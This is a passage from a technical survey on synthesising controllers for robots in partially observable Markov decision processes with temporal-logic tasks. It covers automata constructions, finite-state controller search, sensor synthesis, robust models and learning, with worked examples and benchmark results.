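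The problem does not arise in this form if the agent can see the labels. *Model-free Motion Planning of Autonomous Agents for Complex Tasks* uses limit-deterministic automata with partial observation, but assumes that the agent receives each label as feedback. In the coin world, the agent would see p or q immediately and jump accordingly.

### Could a better automaton preserve the probability exactly?

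A different automaton solves the coin example. After the jump, it can track both halves of the formula and accept if either p or q holds from then on. The agent only has to choose when to jump, and any time after the toss works.

Known decidability results imply, however, that no limit-deterministic construction works for every POMDP. Suppose a translation could turn every POMDP with a co-Büchi objective into one with a Büchi objective, without changing whether an almost-sure policy exists. Chatterjee and colleagues list almost-sure Büchi as solvable in exponential time, so an algorithm could solve any almost-sure co-Büchi problem by translating it first. But almost-sure co-Büchi is undecidable, so no such translation exists. The product with a limit-deterministic automaton also turns co-Büchi objectives into Büchi ones, so for some POMDPs it must change whether an almost-sure policy exists.

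It fails when an agent wins almost surely by taking ever-smaller risks. The agent never knows that it has made its last bad visit, so every jump has some chance of being too early.

The loss in this case is tiny, because a later jump is more likely to be right. A suitable automaton can make the loss arbitrarily small for every LTL formula. It starts by running a deterministic parity automaton. When the agent jumps, the automaton starts tracking the highest priority seen since the jump, and it accepts if that priority is even and appears infinitely often. In any run that satisfies the formula, the priorities above the highest recurring one eventually stop appearing, so every later jump leads to acceptance. If a policy satisfies the formula with probability P, the agent can follow that policy and jump late enough that the automaton accepts with probability arbitrarily close to P.

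With this automaton, the equality of Zhou and colleagues holds for the least upper bound of the achievable probabilities, though there may be no policy that attains this bound. Their planner could use the automaton without changes. In the coin world, the planner would certify a probability of 1, because both possible states are winning after a single jump.

### The cost of avoiding guesses

A planner can avoid the problem by using a deterministic parity automaton, as *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (2014) does. The labels alone determine the automaton's moves, so it accepts a run exactly when the run satisfies the task, whatever the agent can see.

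One drawback is the size of the automaton. Henzinger, Prakash and Thejaswini (2025) note in *Resolving Nondeterminism with Randomness* that nondeterministic Büchi automata can be exponentially smaller than deterministic parity automata. However, Hahn and colleagues prove that constructing an automaton that is good for MDPs from an LTL formula still takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The record-keeping automaton from the previous section starts from a deterministic parity automaton, so it is at least as large as that automaton.

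Henzinger and colleagues study a possible compromise, in which the automaton makes its choices at random. For the coin formula, such an automaton can bet on p or q by tossing its own coin, and toss again whenever the bet turns out wrong. If either half of the formula is true, the automaton almost surely makes only finitely many wrong bets. The product's transition probabilities can include these random choices, so the agent has nothing to guess. If the observations reveal nothing about the automaton's state, the acceptance probability equals the satisfaction probability under every policy. For some co-Büchi tasks, these automata are exponentially smaller than deterministic ones. But requiring finitely many wrong bets is itself a co-Büchi condition, and Henzinger and colleagues prove that random choices don't in general reduce the number of priorities an automaton needs.

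Parity conditions are also hard to turn into rewards, because rewards add up, whereas a single high odd priority that keeps recurring outweighs any number of lower even ones. An earlier method rewards states that should recur and penalises states that shouldn't, with discounting. Hahn and colleagues showed that this method can miss the best policy even when the agent sees the full state.

Parity conditions also make certificates harder to find in a POMDP. The algorithm for winning supports relies on almost-sure Büchi objectives being decidable, but almost-sure parity objectives are undecidable. The lower bound doesn't depend on Büchi conditions, since it requires only a set of states from which one policy wins with probability 1. A planner could therefore use the finite-memory algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues to find such policies for parity objectives. However, that algorithm takes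 exponential time, and even the smallest product in Zhou and colleagues' benchmarks has 180 states.

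## How much memory, and which sensors, does a controller need?

An agent that plans with beliefs must store a model on board, update a distribution over product states after every observation, and often run a search before every action. A finite-state controller needs only a lookup table, which an engineer can check before the robot moves. The designer has to decide how much memory the controller has, and may also be able to choose what the robot's sensors report.

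### Checking a controller

A finite-state controller has a finite set of memory states, one of which is the starting state, and two rules, one for choosing an action and one for updating the memory. In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) write the action rule as a = γ(n, o) and the memory-update rule as n′ = δ(n, o), where n is the current memory state and o the latest observation. In a stochastic controller, the rules give probabilities instead of single choices. A controller with one memory state is memoryless, because it reacts only to the latest observation.

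Once the controller is fixed, the agent has no choices left. The pair (s, n) of a product state and a memory state then evolves as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one and on chance. If Z(s, o) is the probability of reading o in state s, the chain's transition probabilities are

T((s, n), (s′, n′)) = Σₒ Z(s, o) · P(s, γ(n, o), s′) · [δ(n, o) = n′]

where the bracket is 1 if the equation in it holds and 0 otherwise. Let x(s, n) be the probability of reaching a target from (s, n). It is 1 at the target and 0 wherever the chain cannot reach it. Everywhere else, x(s, n) is the average of x over the successors of (s, n), weighted by T. This gives one linear equation for each pair, and a computer can solve the whole system in polynomial time.

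For an endless task, the computer finds the recurrent classes, which are sets of pairs that the chain never leaves once it enters and in which it keeps revisiting every pair. Each class either satisfies or violates the Büchi or parity condition, so the probability of satisfying the task is the probability of ending up in a class that satisfies the condition. Zhou and colleagues' problem with winning states that need different actions can't arise here, because the controller has already fixed the actions.

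### A task that needs one bit of memory

A hospital robot starts in the middle of a three-cell corridor, with a medicine dispenser in the left cell and a bed in the right one. It has to bring exactly one dose to the bed. It receives a dose each time it enters the left cell, and it fails if it collects a second one or reaches the bed with none. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The robot observes which cell it is in but not whether it is carrying a dose.

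A deterministic memoryless controller always leaves the middle cell in the same direction, so it fails. A stochastic one can go left from the middle with probability p, and go right whenever it is at the dispenser. Let x, y and z be its chances of success in the middle without a dose, at the dispenser with one dose, and in the middle with one dose:

x = 0.9 · p · y + 0.1 · x

y = 0.9 · z + 0.1 · y

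z = 0.9 · (1 − p) + 0.1 · z

The solution is x = p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. With two memory states, the robot can go left from the middle until it sees the dispenser, then switch memory states and go right from then on. With this controller, the equations give x = y = z = 1.

The second memory state serves the same purpose as the task automaton here, since it records whether the robot has collected its dose. In harder problems, the controller also needs memory to combine noisy readings, as the junction robot does when it counts reports.

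### Searching by small improvements

The satisfaction probability of a stochastic controller varies smoothly with the controller's own probabilities, so an algorithm can improve the controller in small steps. Sharan uses gradient ascent, which calculates how the satisfaction probability changes with each parameter and adjusts all the parameters together to increase it. It stops when no small change helps, but the controller may still be far from the best one.

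The search can get stuck in the hospital robot example. Suppose the robot's initial controller has two memory states but picks one at random at every step, and in both the robot leaves the middle cell by tossing a fair coin. It succeeds with probability 0.25. The slope of this probability is zero in every direction, because changing how the robot uses its memory makes no difference while both memory states lead to the same behaviour. The search therefore never leaves the initial controller, although a perfect controller of the same size exists. Sharan recommends small random starting values, which avoid this particular problem.

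The method also requires the forbidden actions to be fixed in advance. Its parameters can make a probability very small but never zero, and for a safety task even a tiny chance of a fatal action in every round is too much. For each observation, Sharan's heuristic forbids any action that could lead to a state the robot must avoid. Because it uses only the latest observation, it misses some controllers that work. In one test, a robot had to move between two stations without entering a stairwell. The heuristic found a starting controller when the corridor was four cells wide but not when it was three cells wide. Working controllers do exist for the narrower corridor, but they use older observations to locate the robot.

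In a similar corridor, Sharan varied the number of memory states and ran the search from five random starting points for each number. The robot read its position correctly with probability 0.6. Every feasible controller already satisfied the task with probability 1, so the search could only make the robot visit the stations more often. More memory helped, especially the first few extra states. With one memory state, the robot relies on random movements to reach both stations, but a second state lets it remember which station comes next. The gain was modest, since even the best controllers completed only about one round every 550 steps.

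In a second experiment, the robot had to reach either of two cells and stay there while avoiding hazards. Sharan optimised a controller for each cell separately. The satisfaction probability was 0.974 for the cell near the hazards and 1.000 for the other. With full observation, both probabilities were 1.000.

### Adding memory when the search gets stuck

Sharan and Joel Burdick, the thesis adviser, developed a second method, which can add memory states. It is a form of policy iteration that improves one memory state at a time, solving a linear program to find new action and update probabilities that raise the controller's value. When no memory state can be improved further, the algorithm searches for a belief at which planning one step ahead would beat the current controller, and adds a memory state that takes the better action there.

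For LTL goals, the method rewards visits to the states that should recur, with smaller rewards for later visits. It also requires that the robot never visit the forbidden states once its behaviour has settled. The robot can't observe when that happens, so Sharan divides the memory states into a "transient" group and a "steady" group, and the controller can't return to the transient group after leaving it. Visits earn rewards only while the memory is in the steady group. The safety requirement covers every combination of a rewarded state and a steady memory state, including combinations that never occur, so it can rule out good controllers. The discounted reward also differs from the probability of satisfying the formula, so a controller that collects more reward may satisfy the formula less often. Sharan applied the method to two tasks for the wheel-removing robot, one with a simple reachability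 goal and one that also constrained the order of events.

Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick (2020), in *Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications*, aim at the satisfaction probability itself. They describe the controller's long-run behaviour with the Poisson equation for Markov chains:

g = Tg and g + h = r + Th

Here r is the reward in each state of the chain, g is the long-run average reward from each starting state, and h measures how much the early part of the run differs from that average. If r is 1 in the accepting recurrent classes and 0 elsewhere, g equals the satisfaction probability.

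For a fixed controller these equations are linear. When the algorithm changes the controller, T is unknown as well as g and h, so the equations contain products of unknowns. A McCormick relaxation replaces each product with linear bounds. For two numbers u and v between 0 and 1, it replaces w = uv with

w ≥ 0, w ≥ u + v − 1, w ≤ u and w ≤ v

At u = v = 0.5, the true product is 0.25, but the bounds allow any value from 0 to 0.5. A solution to the relaxed problem is easy to find but may not satisfy the original equations, so the designer should recompute the satisfaction probability for the finished controller. Ahmadi and colleagues also add memory states to escape local maxima. They demonstrate the method on two grid worlds and describe the resulting controllers as sub-optimal.

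### Turning a neural network into a controller

A recurrent neural network can learn a policy from data without a designer choosing its memory. It summarises the history in a hidden state, a list of real numbers that it updates after each observation. This makes the policy hard to verify. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that checking the policy's behaviour on every possible sequence of data of a given length is intractable, whereas a model checker can efficiently verify a finite-state controller.

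*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) extracts a finite-state controller from a trained network. It uses quantized bottleneck insertion, which passes the network's hidden state through a few units that can each take only a few values. Four units with three values each, for example, allow 81 memory states. The extracted controller is stochastic, and a model checker can calculate its satisfaction probability exactly. In the paper's experiments, the approach outperformed traditional synthesis methods by three orders of magnitude and came within 2 per cent of the optimal benchmark values. *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) and *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) belong to the same line of work.

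Extracting a controller from a recurrent network may lose information that the network needed, so the extraction itself provides no formal guarantees, as Chakraborty and colleagues object. But if the extracted controller passes the model checker, that result is as reliable as it would be for any other controller.

### Learning a controller from a planner

CPLUS, a method Chakraborty and colleagues published in May 2026, learns a controller by querying a planner called DESPOT, which samples possible futures to choose an action. DESPOT works well on large problems but gives no guarantee, so CPLUS uses it only for suggestions and relies on a model checker, Storm, for the guarantee.

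The learning part adapts L*, an algorithm that reconstructs a finite automaton from queries about its behaviour. CPLUS keeps a table of histories and queries DESPOT for the action to take after each one, and after various continuations. CPLUS assigns two histories to the same memory state if DESPOT returns the same actions for both throughout. Storm then calculates whether the resulting controller stays safe with probability above the threshold. If it doesn't, Storm returns a set of runs that end in failure. CPLUS searches these runs for a point where the controller's action differs from DESPOT's, adds the missing distinction to its table and repeats the process.

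For example, a robot on a 4 × 3 grid has to stay on safe cells with probability above 0.7. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and the robot sees only the colour of its cell. The first controller always moves right, so the robot leaves the grid within four moves with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which should be below 0.3. DESPOT would have turned the robot after three moves, so CPLUS adds memory to count them. The new controller has four memory states and keeps the robot safe with probability 0.9³ = 0.729.

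CPLUS handles three kinds of objective:

- staying safe forever with probability above a threshold;
- reaching a target within a fixed number of steps;
- reaching a target while avoiding bad states.

A controller that reaches the target often enough within a step limit also does so without the limit, so designers can use step-limited objectives to certify ordinary reachability. The method still can't handle general LTL. It assumes that the robot can observe when it enters a bad state, but this makes no difference for these objectives because nothing the robot does after a failure can undo it. The robot can therefore act as if it had not failed.

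If DESPOT's advice amounts to a finite-state controller that meets the threshold with some margin, CPLUS is guaranteed to find a controller that meets it too. Otherwise it may fail or run forever. DESPOT also discounts the future, so it gives distant failures less weight. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in the experiments, a failure after 50 steps counts 8 per cent as much as an immediate one. This can lead to poor advice, but Storm's check still prevents CPLUS from returning an unsafe controller.

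### What the benchmarks show

Chakraborty and colleagues compared CPLUS with PAYNT and Storm. PAYNT searches through controllers of increasing size. Storm can also act as a planner, by exploring part of the space of beliefs. Each tool had ten minutes per problem. The table shows some of the results, including those for a game in which the player draws cards from a deck and has to work out which card is missing or duplicated.

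| Problem | Required probability | CPLUS with DESPOT | PAYNT | Probability reached by Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 16 states | 0.99 | 25 memory states, 78 s | 5 memory states, 1.4 s | 1.00 |
| Hallway with 50 moves to count | 0.99 | 53 memory states, 139 s | none found | 1.00 |
| Missing card, deck of 4 | 0.5 | 48 memory states, 12 s | 2 memory states, 0.16 s | 0.91 |
| Missing card, deck of 5 | 0.5 | 118 memory states, 45 s | none found | 0.85 |
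| Duplicated card, deck of 4 | 0.5 | 356 memory states, 225 s | none found | 0.56 |
| Duplicated card, deck of 5 | 0.5 | none found | none found | 0.51 |
| Rock sampling, 4 × 4 grid | 0.5 | 12 memory states, 33 s | 1 memory state, 0.05 s | 1.00 |

PAYNT was faster on every problem it solved, and its controllers were smaller. But the number of candidate controllers grows very quickly with memory. With four actions and three observations, there are 64 deterministic controllers with one memory state, 262,144 with two and about 3 × 10¹⁹ with five. CPLUS doesn't search through these candidates, so it can find much larger controllers. It does worse when there are many different observations, because each one adds to the table.

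On random grids where the robot had to avoid holes forever, Storm found no useful policy, even after exploring millions of beliefs. CPLUS met a threshold of 0.2 on all 20 grids. At a threshold of 0.5, it succeeded on all five of the smallest grids but on none of the five largest. PAYNT solved 19 of the 20 grids at 0.5, in about a hundredth of a second or less, with a single memory state. Since all safe cells look the same to the robot, a controller with one memory state repeats the same action forever.

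On these benchmarks, CPLUS solved no problem that both other tools missed. Storm solved all the problems in the table, and PAYNT did better on the random grids. CPLUS should be most useful for endless safety tasks that need a lot of memory, but the safety grids needed hardly any. CPLUS can also compress another planner's policy: with Storm as its planner, it solved the four-card duplicate problem with 108 memory states, whereas Storm's own policy covered 2,526 beliefs. Chakraborty and colleagues reasonably recommend CPLUS as one tool among several.

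### How much memory is enough?

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy stays safe with probability above a threshold, some finite-state controller does too. They construct the controller by waiting until the agent reaches a belief from which it can stay safe with certainty, then switching to a finite-memory policy. This step needs a small repair, because an agent can stay safe forever without reaching such a belief. Suppose the world is either harmless or causes a failure with probability 0.5 at each step, and the agent can't observe which. After 20 steps without a failure, the agent is almost sure the world is harmless, but it never becomes certain.

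The theorem still holds because near-certainty is enough. In almost all runs that stay safe, the belief eventually puts nearly all its probability on states from which a single finite-memory policy is certain to stay safe. The controller can follow the original policy for a long but fixed time and then switch to this finite-memory policy. The designer can make the extra risk as small as they like by setting the switch late enough.

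The theorem gives no waiting time, and no algorithm can compute a general limit on the memory required. If one could, we could list every deterministic controller up to that limit and check each exactly, which would decide the undecidable problem of whether a policy can beat the threshold. For almost-sure parity objectives, there is a limit on the memory a finite-memory controller needs, but it is far too large to be useful.

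For Büchi objectives, even the theorem fails. The agent that has to wait longer before each commitment than before the last can score infinitely often with probability close to 1, but with any finite-state controller it does so with probability 0.

In practice, designers add memory until the controller is good enough or they run out of computing time. A successful check proves that the controller works, but when a search fails, a larger controller or a different starting point might still have worked.

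### Looking only when it matters

Better information can reduce the need for memory and computation. The hospital robot would need no memory if a sensor detected whether its tray was empty. In *Integrating active sensing into reactive synthesis with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014), the robot can request information during the run. The paper uses a two-player game rather than a POMDP. The environment may act as an opponent, and the robot tracks only the set B of states it could be in, without assigning them probabilities.

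The algorithm first computes a winning strategy for a robot that sees everything. During the run, it compares two sets of actions:

- Progress(B), the actions that this strategy would choose in at least one state in B;
- allow(B), the actions that keep the robot in a winning position whichever state in B is the true one.

If every action in Progress(B) is also in allow(B), the robot picks one of them at random. Otherwise it queries its sensors. The algorithm builds a tree of possible sensor results and chooses the fewest queries that guarantee a set B from which the robot can act again.

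At the junction, the full-information strategy sends the robot right if the spill is on the left, and left if it is on the right. Neither action is safe in both cases, so the robot has to look. If both corridors were clear at first and the spill lay further ahead, the robot could drive on without looking.

The robot succeeds with probability 1 if its sensors can always resolve such situations. Each random choice has some chance of being right, and a wrong choice still leaves the robot in a winning position, so it eventually makes enough right choices in a row. That could take a long time, because with two equally likely options at each step, the chance of ten right choices in a row is 1 in 1,024.

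Fu and Topcu tested this on a 7 × 7 grid, where a robot had to keep visiting three regions in order without running into a moving monster, the Wumpus. The robot couldn't see the Wumpus but could check whether a chosen cell smelled of it. Without these checks, no strategy could succeed with probability 1. Over 1,000 steps, including sensing and the Wumpus's moves, the robot reached the accepting states of the game 14 times. At times the robot knew only that the Wumpus was somewhere among the 43 positions in its territory, but it didn't check while there was no immediate danger. Preparing the game and its full-information strategy took less than a minute, and each decision took less than a millisecond.

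These results assume sensors that never make mistakes and can be used without penalty. They don't cover the noisy junction sensor, and Fu and Topcu leave noise to future work. The grid-world robots that Kalagarla and colleagues tested could plan detours around noisy readings, but their solver had to plan over beliefs to do so.

### Choosing the sensors and the memory together

A designer who hasn't yet built the robot can choose its sensors to suit the task. In *Sensor Synthesis for POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, Chatterjee, Chmelík and Topcu (2017) start from a model with known states and transitions but incomplete observations. They ask whether adding at most ν observations lets a policy with at most μ memory states reach a target with probability 1.

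In their smallest example, a robot starts in the leftmost of three cells and has to grab a treasure in the rightmost. Hitting a wall or grabbing in the wrong cell is fatal. If all the cells look the same, the robot needs three memory states, one for each of the two moves right and one for the grab. If the last cell looks different, it needs only two, one for each action, because the action in this model depends only on the memory state. Under Chakraborty and colleagues' definition, where the action also depends on the latest observation, one memory state would be enough in the second case. Memory sizes from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

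Deciding whether a sensor and policy exist that reach the target with probability 1 is NP-complete when the limits on memory and observations, μ and ν, are constants or at most polynomial in the size of the model. A computer can quickly check a proposed sensor and policy by confirming that the target remains reachable from every situation the robot could get into. This check is enough because success with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible. Without limits on memory and observations, the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

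Chatterjee and colleagues translate the question into a large formula of true-or-false variables and give it to a SAT solver, which looks for values that make the formula true. The variables record which observations each state can produce, which actions and memory updates the policy can use, and which combinations of state and memory can occur. Further variables record whether each combination has a path to the target of at most j steps, where j never needs to exceed |S| · μ.

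They tested the method on three standard problems and found that all of them could work with far fewer observations than in earlier models:

- In Escape, where a robot has to avoid capture, the original model had 179 observations, but five were enough with five memory states. On the smallest grid, the robot could manage with four observations if it had eight memory states, or three if it had twelve. The largest grid had 10,003 states and took 25 minutes.
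- In Hallway, two observations were enough instead of 16. The smallest building required three memory states and the larger ones four. In the larger buildings, a third observation did not make up for a missing fourth memory state.
- In RockSample, the original model had 15 observations. With six rocks, the rover needed two observations and three memory states. With seven rocks, it needed three of each, and the solver took 87 minutes to find them.

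The figure of 179 overstates the saving on the smallest Escape grid. That model has only 19 states, so a sensor with one fixed reading per state can produce at most 19 different readings.

The solver may also group states in ways that no real sensor could. In Hallway, it could give the same reading to two cells at opposite ends of a building and different readings to two neighbouring cells that look identical. Chatterjee and colleagues let the designer rule this out by requiring certain states to have the same observations. Noise is a harder problem because the method considers only which readings are possible. It therefore treats a sensor that is wrong once in a million readings the same as one that is wrong half the time.

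The published method covers only reachability, but a designer could use it for a co-safe LTL task by first building the product with the task automaton. The solver might then produce a sensor that reports the robot's progress on the task, such as whether it has already touched the spill. To prevent this, the designer can require product states with the same world state to have the same observations. The robot then has to track its progress in memory, unless the designer decides a wheel-inspection sensor is worth the cost.

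## What if the model of the world is uncertain, unknown or contested?

A model checker can calculate exactly how often a finite-state controller succeeds, but only in the model the designer supplies. The designer may know the probabilities in that model only to within a range, or may have to learn them from the robot's experience. An opponent who wants the robot to fail may also be acting in the same world.

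### Probabilities known only to within a range

A robust POMDP replaces each transition distribution with a set of allowed distributions. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study sets with a finite description. For every state and action, the designer lists a few distributions, and the set contains these and all their mixtures. An imaginary second player, the environment, picks from the sets and tries to make the task fail. Each step goes as follows:

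1. The agent chooses an action based on its own past observations.
2. The environment sees this action and has past observations of its own. It chooses an allowed distribution for every state that the world could be in.
3. The world moves according to the distribution for its true state, and both sides receive new observations.

The robust value is the highest satisfaction probability that the agent can guarantee against every environment.

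Suppose the junction robot has time for only two readings. When the left corridor is clear, its sensor normally reports "clear" with probability 0.9, but dust on the lens can lower this to as little as 0.5. When the spill is on the left, the sensor wrongly reports "clear" with probability 0.2. In a robust POMDP, the latest reading is part of the state, so uncertainty about the sensor becomes uncertainty about the transition probabilities.

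With a clean lens, the best policy goes right when the two readings disagree, and succeeds with probability 0.885. With a dusty lens, its success probability falls to (0.25 + 0.96)/2 = 0.605. A policy that goes left when the readings disagree succeeds with probability only 0.815 with a clean lens, but (0.75 + 0.64)/2 = 0.695 with a dusty one. If the designer requires success in two runs out of three, only the second policy meets the requirement with a dusty lens, even though the first is best for the nominal model. The second policy is also the best robust two-reading policy, because no other does better than 0.695 at the dusty extreme and its success probability only rises as the lens gets cleaner.

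Latha and colleagues solve robust POMDPs by turning them into partially observable stochastic games, in which two players with different observations take turns. When the agent takes action a in state s, the game moves to an intermediate state (s, a), where the second player picks one of the listed distributions. At the junction, the second player would set the sensor to 0.5 or 0.9, and could reach any value in between by randomising. The game grows only linearly with the size of the robust POMDP, including its lists of distributions.

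They also prove the converse, that a robust POMDP can represent any such game with alternating turns. This direction is harder because the second player in a game receives a new observation just before it moves, while the environment in a robust POMDP does not. The construction adds a state in which the agent has only one action, so that the environment can observe before choosing. Because the translation works both ways, both algorithms and hardness results carry over between the two models.

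The equivalence holds for four questions: whether a policy can satisfy the task surely, almost surely, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, or with at least a given probability. Sure satisfaction means that every possible run satisfies the formula. A robot that retries a slippery move until it works succeeds almost surely but not surely, because an endless series of slips is possible.

If the environment sees the full state, uncertainty about the probabilities doesn't change which of the three familiar questions are decidable, and the decidable ones are still EXPTIME-complete. Sure satisfaction is EXPTIME-complete for all omega-regular objectives. If the environment sees only part of the state, nobody knows whether almost-sure reachability and Büchi objectives are decidable. A designer can still use the algorithm for an environment that sees the full state, because a policy that wins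 against that environment also wins against any environment that sees less.

The model is pessimistic in two ways. The environment may choose new probabilities at every step, so a robot can't learn how dusty its lens is by testing the sensor on a known object. The environment also chooses them separately for each state and action. Even if one wet floor makes every cell equally slippery, the model allows the robot's current cell to always be the worst one. The guarantees still hold, but the best robust policy may be more cautious than necessary.

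The paper contains no experiments, but the worst case for a given finite-state controller is easy to calculate because only the environment's choices remain open. If the designer assumes that the environment observes everything, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), and the lowest satisfaction probability can be computed in polynomial time.

*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, October 2026) proved a similar equivalence for rewards. Its translation preserves the whole probability distribution of the reward, up to a constant factor, so it covers risk measures such as CVaR as well as expected reward. The table shows what this implies for deciding whether a policy can guarantee a value above a threshold.

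| Reward | Expected value | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Total over a fixed number of steps | decidable | decidable |
| Total over an endless run | undecidable | undecidable |
| Long-run average | undecidable | undecidable |
| Discounted total | undecidable, but an algorithm can approximate the value | undecidable, but an algorithm can approximate the value |

The first row also applies to LTLf tasks with a fixed deadline, because the probability of satisfying such a task is an expected reward in the product. The results cover one reward at a time, so they don't settle the problem Kalagarla and colleagues study, where the agent maximises reward subject to a minimum satisfaction probability.

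### Learning the model from experience

Ranges of probabilities usually come from data. Suppose an engineer tests the junction sensor 1,000 times with the left corridor clear, and it reports "clear" 900 times. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, then puts the true probability between about 0.857 and 0.943, with 95 per cent confidence. A robust policy for this range keeps its guarantee with the same confidence. A robot that has to learn while it operates has a harder problem, because it can't count transitions between states it doesn't see.

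In 2021, Yu Wang, Alper Kamil Bozkurt and Miroslav Pajic proposed a learning method for POMDPs with unknown probabilities, in *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They write tasks in iLTL (inequality LTL), a logic about sequences of state distributions. Each atomic proposition is a function f that holds at a belief b if f(b) > 0. One of their formulas has this form:

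eventually always (b(unsafe) < 0.1), or eventually always (b(goal) > 0.8)

It is true if, from some point on, the agent always gives the unsafe region a probability below 0.1, or always gives the goal region a probability above 0.8.

A formula about beliefs can differ greatly from the corresponding formula about a single run. Suppose a robot without sensors has a fresh 5 per cent chance of being on a hazardous cell at every step. Its belief satisfies "always b(hazard) < 0.1" with certainty, yet the chance that it avoids the hazard for 50 steps is only about 8 per cent, and over an endless run it is zero. A run can also satisfy its formula when the belief does not. A robot that moves at random between rooms A and B visits A infinitely often with probability 1, but if it can't tell the rooms apart, its belief in A never rises above 0.8.

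iLTL is more useful when the designer wants the robot to find something out. "Eventually b(left clear) > 0.95 or b(left clear) < 0.05" tells the junction robot to locate the spill with reasonable confidence. An LTL formula about the world's labels can't express this.

The method runs the task automaton on the agent's beliefs and learns two functions of the belief, automaton state and action. Q_p is the highest probability of satisfying the formula after that action, and Q_r is the highest expected discounted reward. The agent picks the action with the highest Q_r among those with Q_p = 1, but occasionally explores with a random action. The algorithm estimates both functions by repeating an action from the same belief and averaging over the beliefs that follow.

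Wang and colleagues state that the algorithm converges, but they report no experiments, and the argument has several gaps:

- The algorithm updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, which requires the transition and observation probabilities that are supposed to be unknown.
- It jumps back to earlier beliefs to collect more samples. A simulator can do this, but a robot in a warehouse can't.
- It gives every accepting state a Q_p value of 1, although a single visit doesn't satisfy a Büchi condition.
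- The proof treats Q_p as a maximum of finitely many linear functions of the belief. For the formula "b(goal) > 0.8 now", the satisfaction probability jumps from 0 to 1 as the belief in the goal passes 0.8, and no such maximum can do that.

Even if these gaps were closed, the rule Q_p = 1 would be hard to apply to finite data, because an action that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 90 per cent chance of passing 100 trials without failing.

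Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, simplify the problem by letting the agent see the full state, so only the dynamics are unknown. The problem still resembles a POMDP because the true model is hidden and never changes, like the location of the spill. The agent keeps a belief over possible models and updates it after every move.

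Before each action, their planner repeatedly draws a model from this belief and simulates a run in it. Each simulation also tracks the task automaton and stops with a value of 0 once the automaton can no longer accept. The agent gets a reward for reaching accepting states and smaller rewards for progress towards them. The table compares the method with a model-free one on a slippery 10 × 10 grid.

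| Task | Bayesian method | Model-free method | Training episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 99.3% | 98.1% | 200 against 200 |
| Reach two goals in order and avoid a hazard | 99.4% | 96.8% | 75 against 125 |
| Reach three goals in order | 99.8% | 99.5% | 75 against 125 |
| Keep visiting two goals | 4.54 rounds | 3.94 rounds | 300 against 400 |

The main benefit is faster learning, since both methods eventually reach high success rates on the finite tasks. Tracking the automaton during the search was essential. Without it, the agent completed the three-goal task only 7.8 per cent of the time after the same amount of training. The average number of rounds is a weaker measure because an erratic policy can score well on it, as Hahn and colleagues showed.

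Hau and Abate prove no bound on the satisfaction probability. Their planner aims for the best average result over the models it considers possible, so it may accept poor results in an unlikely model that a robust policy would have to handle. They also tested a cautious version that looks one step ahead and, if an action seems too risky, replaces it with the second-best one. Over 40 training episodes, this reduced the average number of violations from 21.5 to 18.7. The improvement may be so small because the agent does not check whether the second-best action is safer.

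*Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (2026) includes partial observation. Its agent plans using beliefs and learns to meet explicit deadlines on a 10 × 10 grid. The learned policies missed the deadlines only occasionally. The method assumes that the agent always knows the automaton state, which rules out cases like the junction. According to *PlatoLTL* (2026), most work on reinforcement learning with LTL tasks assumes that the agent receives the true labels. It mentions relaxing this assumption by letting the agent query uncertain labels or keep a belief over automaton states.

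A designer who knows only part of the model can still obtain firm guarantees. *REBA* (2026) describes shields, which restrict a learning agent to actions that keep it within a region from which it can stay safe or complete its task. For almost-sure objectives that depend only on belief supports, a designer can compute this region from a list of possible transitions and observations, without knowing their probabilities. The agent can then learn to maximise reward within the shield. Such a shield doesn't help at the junction, where no almost-sure policy exists. A designer there would want a certified lower bound on the satisfaction probability. Zhou and colleagues compute such bounds, but their method needs a model, and they leave a model-free version to future work.

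### An opponent in the same world

In *Secure Control in Partially Observable Environments to Satisfy LTL Specifications*, Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2020) study a defender that must satisfy an LTL formula and an adversary that tries to prevent this. Both have noisy sensors and act at the same time, and their actions together determine the transition probabilities. The defender commits to a policy first, and the adversary chooses its own policy knowing the defender's.

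This adversary is weaker than the environment in a robust POMDP because it acts at the same time as the robot, not in response to the robot's choice. Suppose a robot has to get through either of two doors, and the adversary can block one of them at each step. If the robot picks a door by tossing a coin at every step, the adversary blocks it only half the time, so the robot eventually gets through with probability 1. An environment that responds to the robot's choice can block it forever.

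To make the problem tractable, Ramasubramanian and colleagues restrict both sides to finite-state controllers. They also assume that the defender knows how many memory states the adversary has, though not how it uses them. The world, the task automaton and the two controllers then form a single Markov chain, from which a computer can calculate the satisfaction probability, as it can with one controller.

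The first algorithm looks for pairs of controllers that give a positive satisfaction probability. It starts with every action allowed and removes a defender action if some adversary response could lead to a bad state. The algorithm is sound, so every pair it returns works, but it can miss solutions because it uses only the latest observations. A second algorithm tries to maximise the satisfaction probability against the worst adversary of the given size. A third can add memory states to the defender's controller.

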